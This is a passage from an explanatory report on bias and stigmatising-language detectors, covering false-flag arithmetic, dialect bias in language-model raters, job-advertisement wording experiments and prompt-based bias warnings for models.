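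Real classifiers make more mistakes than the last column suggests. Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, trained several on sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Their F1 scores were 0.72 to 0.77 for bias and 0.81 to 0.90 for stereotypes. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

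Some errors affected the people a detector should protect. One classifier wrongly flagged descriptions of a gay chef who hosted dinner parties and a Ghanaian friend who was good at sports. Both errors disappeared when the classifier was trained to recognise stereotypes as well as bias. The three people who labelled the sentences also agreed less about bias than about stereotypes, so part of the lower score may reflect disagreement about what bias is.

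### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong, even if its error rate is low, when the wording it detects is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 notes contain stigmatising wording. A detector that finds 90% of them gives 180 correct flags. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,800 notes, it gives 490 wrong ones.

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{180}{180+490} \approx 27\%$$

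The same detector looks much better where the wording is more common:

| Notes with the wording, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 74 | 496 | 13% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The first row uses the rate at which Beach and colleagues found language of doubt in hospital notes. The third uses the midpoint of the 10–20% range expected in the home-care protocol. The last row is like the test data in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a study of addiction care that used 38,552 notes with stigmatising terms and an equal number without. Balanced data are useful for training a detector, but a smaller share of its flags would be correct on a hospital's own notes.

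A stricter setting reduces wrong flags but misses more true cases. If the detector found 70% of the 200 notes and flagged only 1% of the others, it would give 140 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so 59% of its flags would be correct.

The harm a wrong flag does depends on what the flag triggers. Minder and colleagues checked 975 documents that their classifier had given its highest harm rating. A second model confirmed that rating for only 2.7% and judged 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code. These errors were tolerable because a wrong flag only added a short note to a harmless training document, whereas each wrong flag on a hospital ward interrupts someone's work.

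### When the detector shares the bias

Now suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of the non-stigmatising notes by a second group of writers, perhaps because they use another dialect. If this group also writes 10,000 notes, 200 of them stigmatising, the detector wrongly flags 980, twice as many as for the first group, and only 16% of the flags on the second group's notes are correct. A vendor who pooled both groups would report a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, and readers could not see the difference between the groups.

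Language models may well produce such a gap, since they rate some dialects more harshly than others. When Törnberg gave 19 models angry or frustrated messages in two dialects, 18 rated the African American English versions as more toxic, by an average of 9 more "yes" answers per hundred. All 19 rated them as angrier, by 15 more per hundred. Some of the messages may have deserved a flag in either dialect, but not because of the dialect.

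This objection is serious, but developers can test for the problem by running the detector on matched pairs in both dialects and checking whether it flags one dialect more often. Asking another language model to check the flags is less useful, because nearly all the models in Törnberg's experiment leaned the same way.

### Job advertisements

If nearly three in four flags are wrong, writers may start dismissing all of them. An organisation can avoid this by having its own staff edit the text, which also saves the writers work. A job site for the technology industry in Latin America took this approach in an experiment by Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), reported in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*.

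Spanish job advertisements traditionally use masculine nouns for everyone, such as "ingeniero" for an engineer. Over seven months in 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,535 advertisements either to the site's usual checks or to additional editing, in which staff made changes such as replacing "ingeniero" with "ingeniera/o". Employers could refuse the changes, but only two of about 1,240 did.

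The editing had no overall effect on women's share of applicants. The estimate was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to +1.3. Almost every employer accepted the edits, so ignored suggestions can't explain this result.

The edits did make a difference where they were unusual. Women's share rose by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6%, when only about a fifth of the similar advertisements posted around the same time were also in the edited group. Del Carpio and Fujiwara think women read neutral wording as a sign of a better employer, but can learn little from it once every employer uses it. A second experiment supports this explanation. Women in technology expected a more inclusive workplace from a neutral advertisement, especially if they had just seen one with masculine wording. A checker that every employer used might therefore change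 little in the short run, though neither experiment could detect slower effects.

English-language tools usually look for stereotyped words instead of grammatical gender. MIT Sloan describes commercial programs that flag such words and replace them with more neutral ones. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho (2023) tested whether such wording affects who applies and found negligible effects. Their first study covered 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to the recruitment site ERE.

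WIAReport's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023) summarises their second study, an experiment with 2,500 job seekers. Each person saw a feminine, masculine or neutral version of the same advertisement, from a recruiter who was a woman, a man or of unstated gender. "Committed" and "helpful" counted as feminine words, and "decisive" and "aggressive" as masculine. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on whether women applied. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but the much larger first study also found only a tiny difference.

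These results concern how people respond to advertisements. They don't rule out that changing the wording of a reference or a clinical note could change how a model scores the person described.

### Flags for models that read and write

A flag in a prompt can warn a model about the text it is going to read. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested general warnings and similar prompts on two Llama models, using questions about people. The prompts made the models better at answering "unknown" when the accompanying text gave no answer, but sharply reduced their accuracy when it did. A model given such a warning might fail to report a missed dose that a patient's note clearly records. A flag on one doubtful phrase might reduce accuracy less, but that would need to be tested separately.

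A label can also steer a model while it writes. *PREADD* (2023) compared a model's predictions with and without the sentence "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes" in front, then pushed the output away from whatever the sentence made more likely. In sentences about 40 occupations, this reduced the bias in the model's choice of pronouns by over 20% more than competing methods. Using an ordinary prompt instead gave worse results than the unmodified model.

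A hospital or employer can run a detector on finished output and show the flags to whoever reads the text. This would catch an insulting phrase in a summary, but not the main fault Rickman found in Gemma's summaries of care records, which was that the summaries left out more of women's illnesses than men's. A phrase like "health complications" is acceptable in itself, and a reader can notice the omission only by comparing the summary with the original notes or with the summary for a man in the same condition. A résumé score is even harder to flag because it contains no words.
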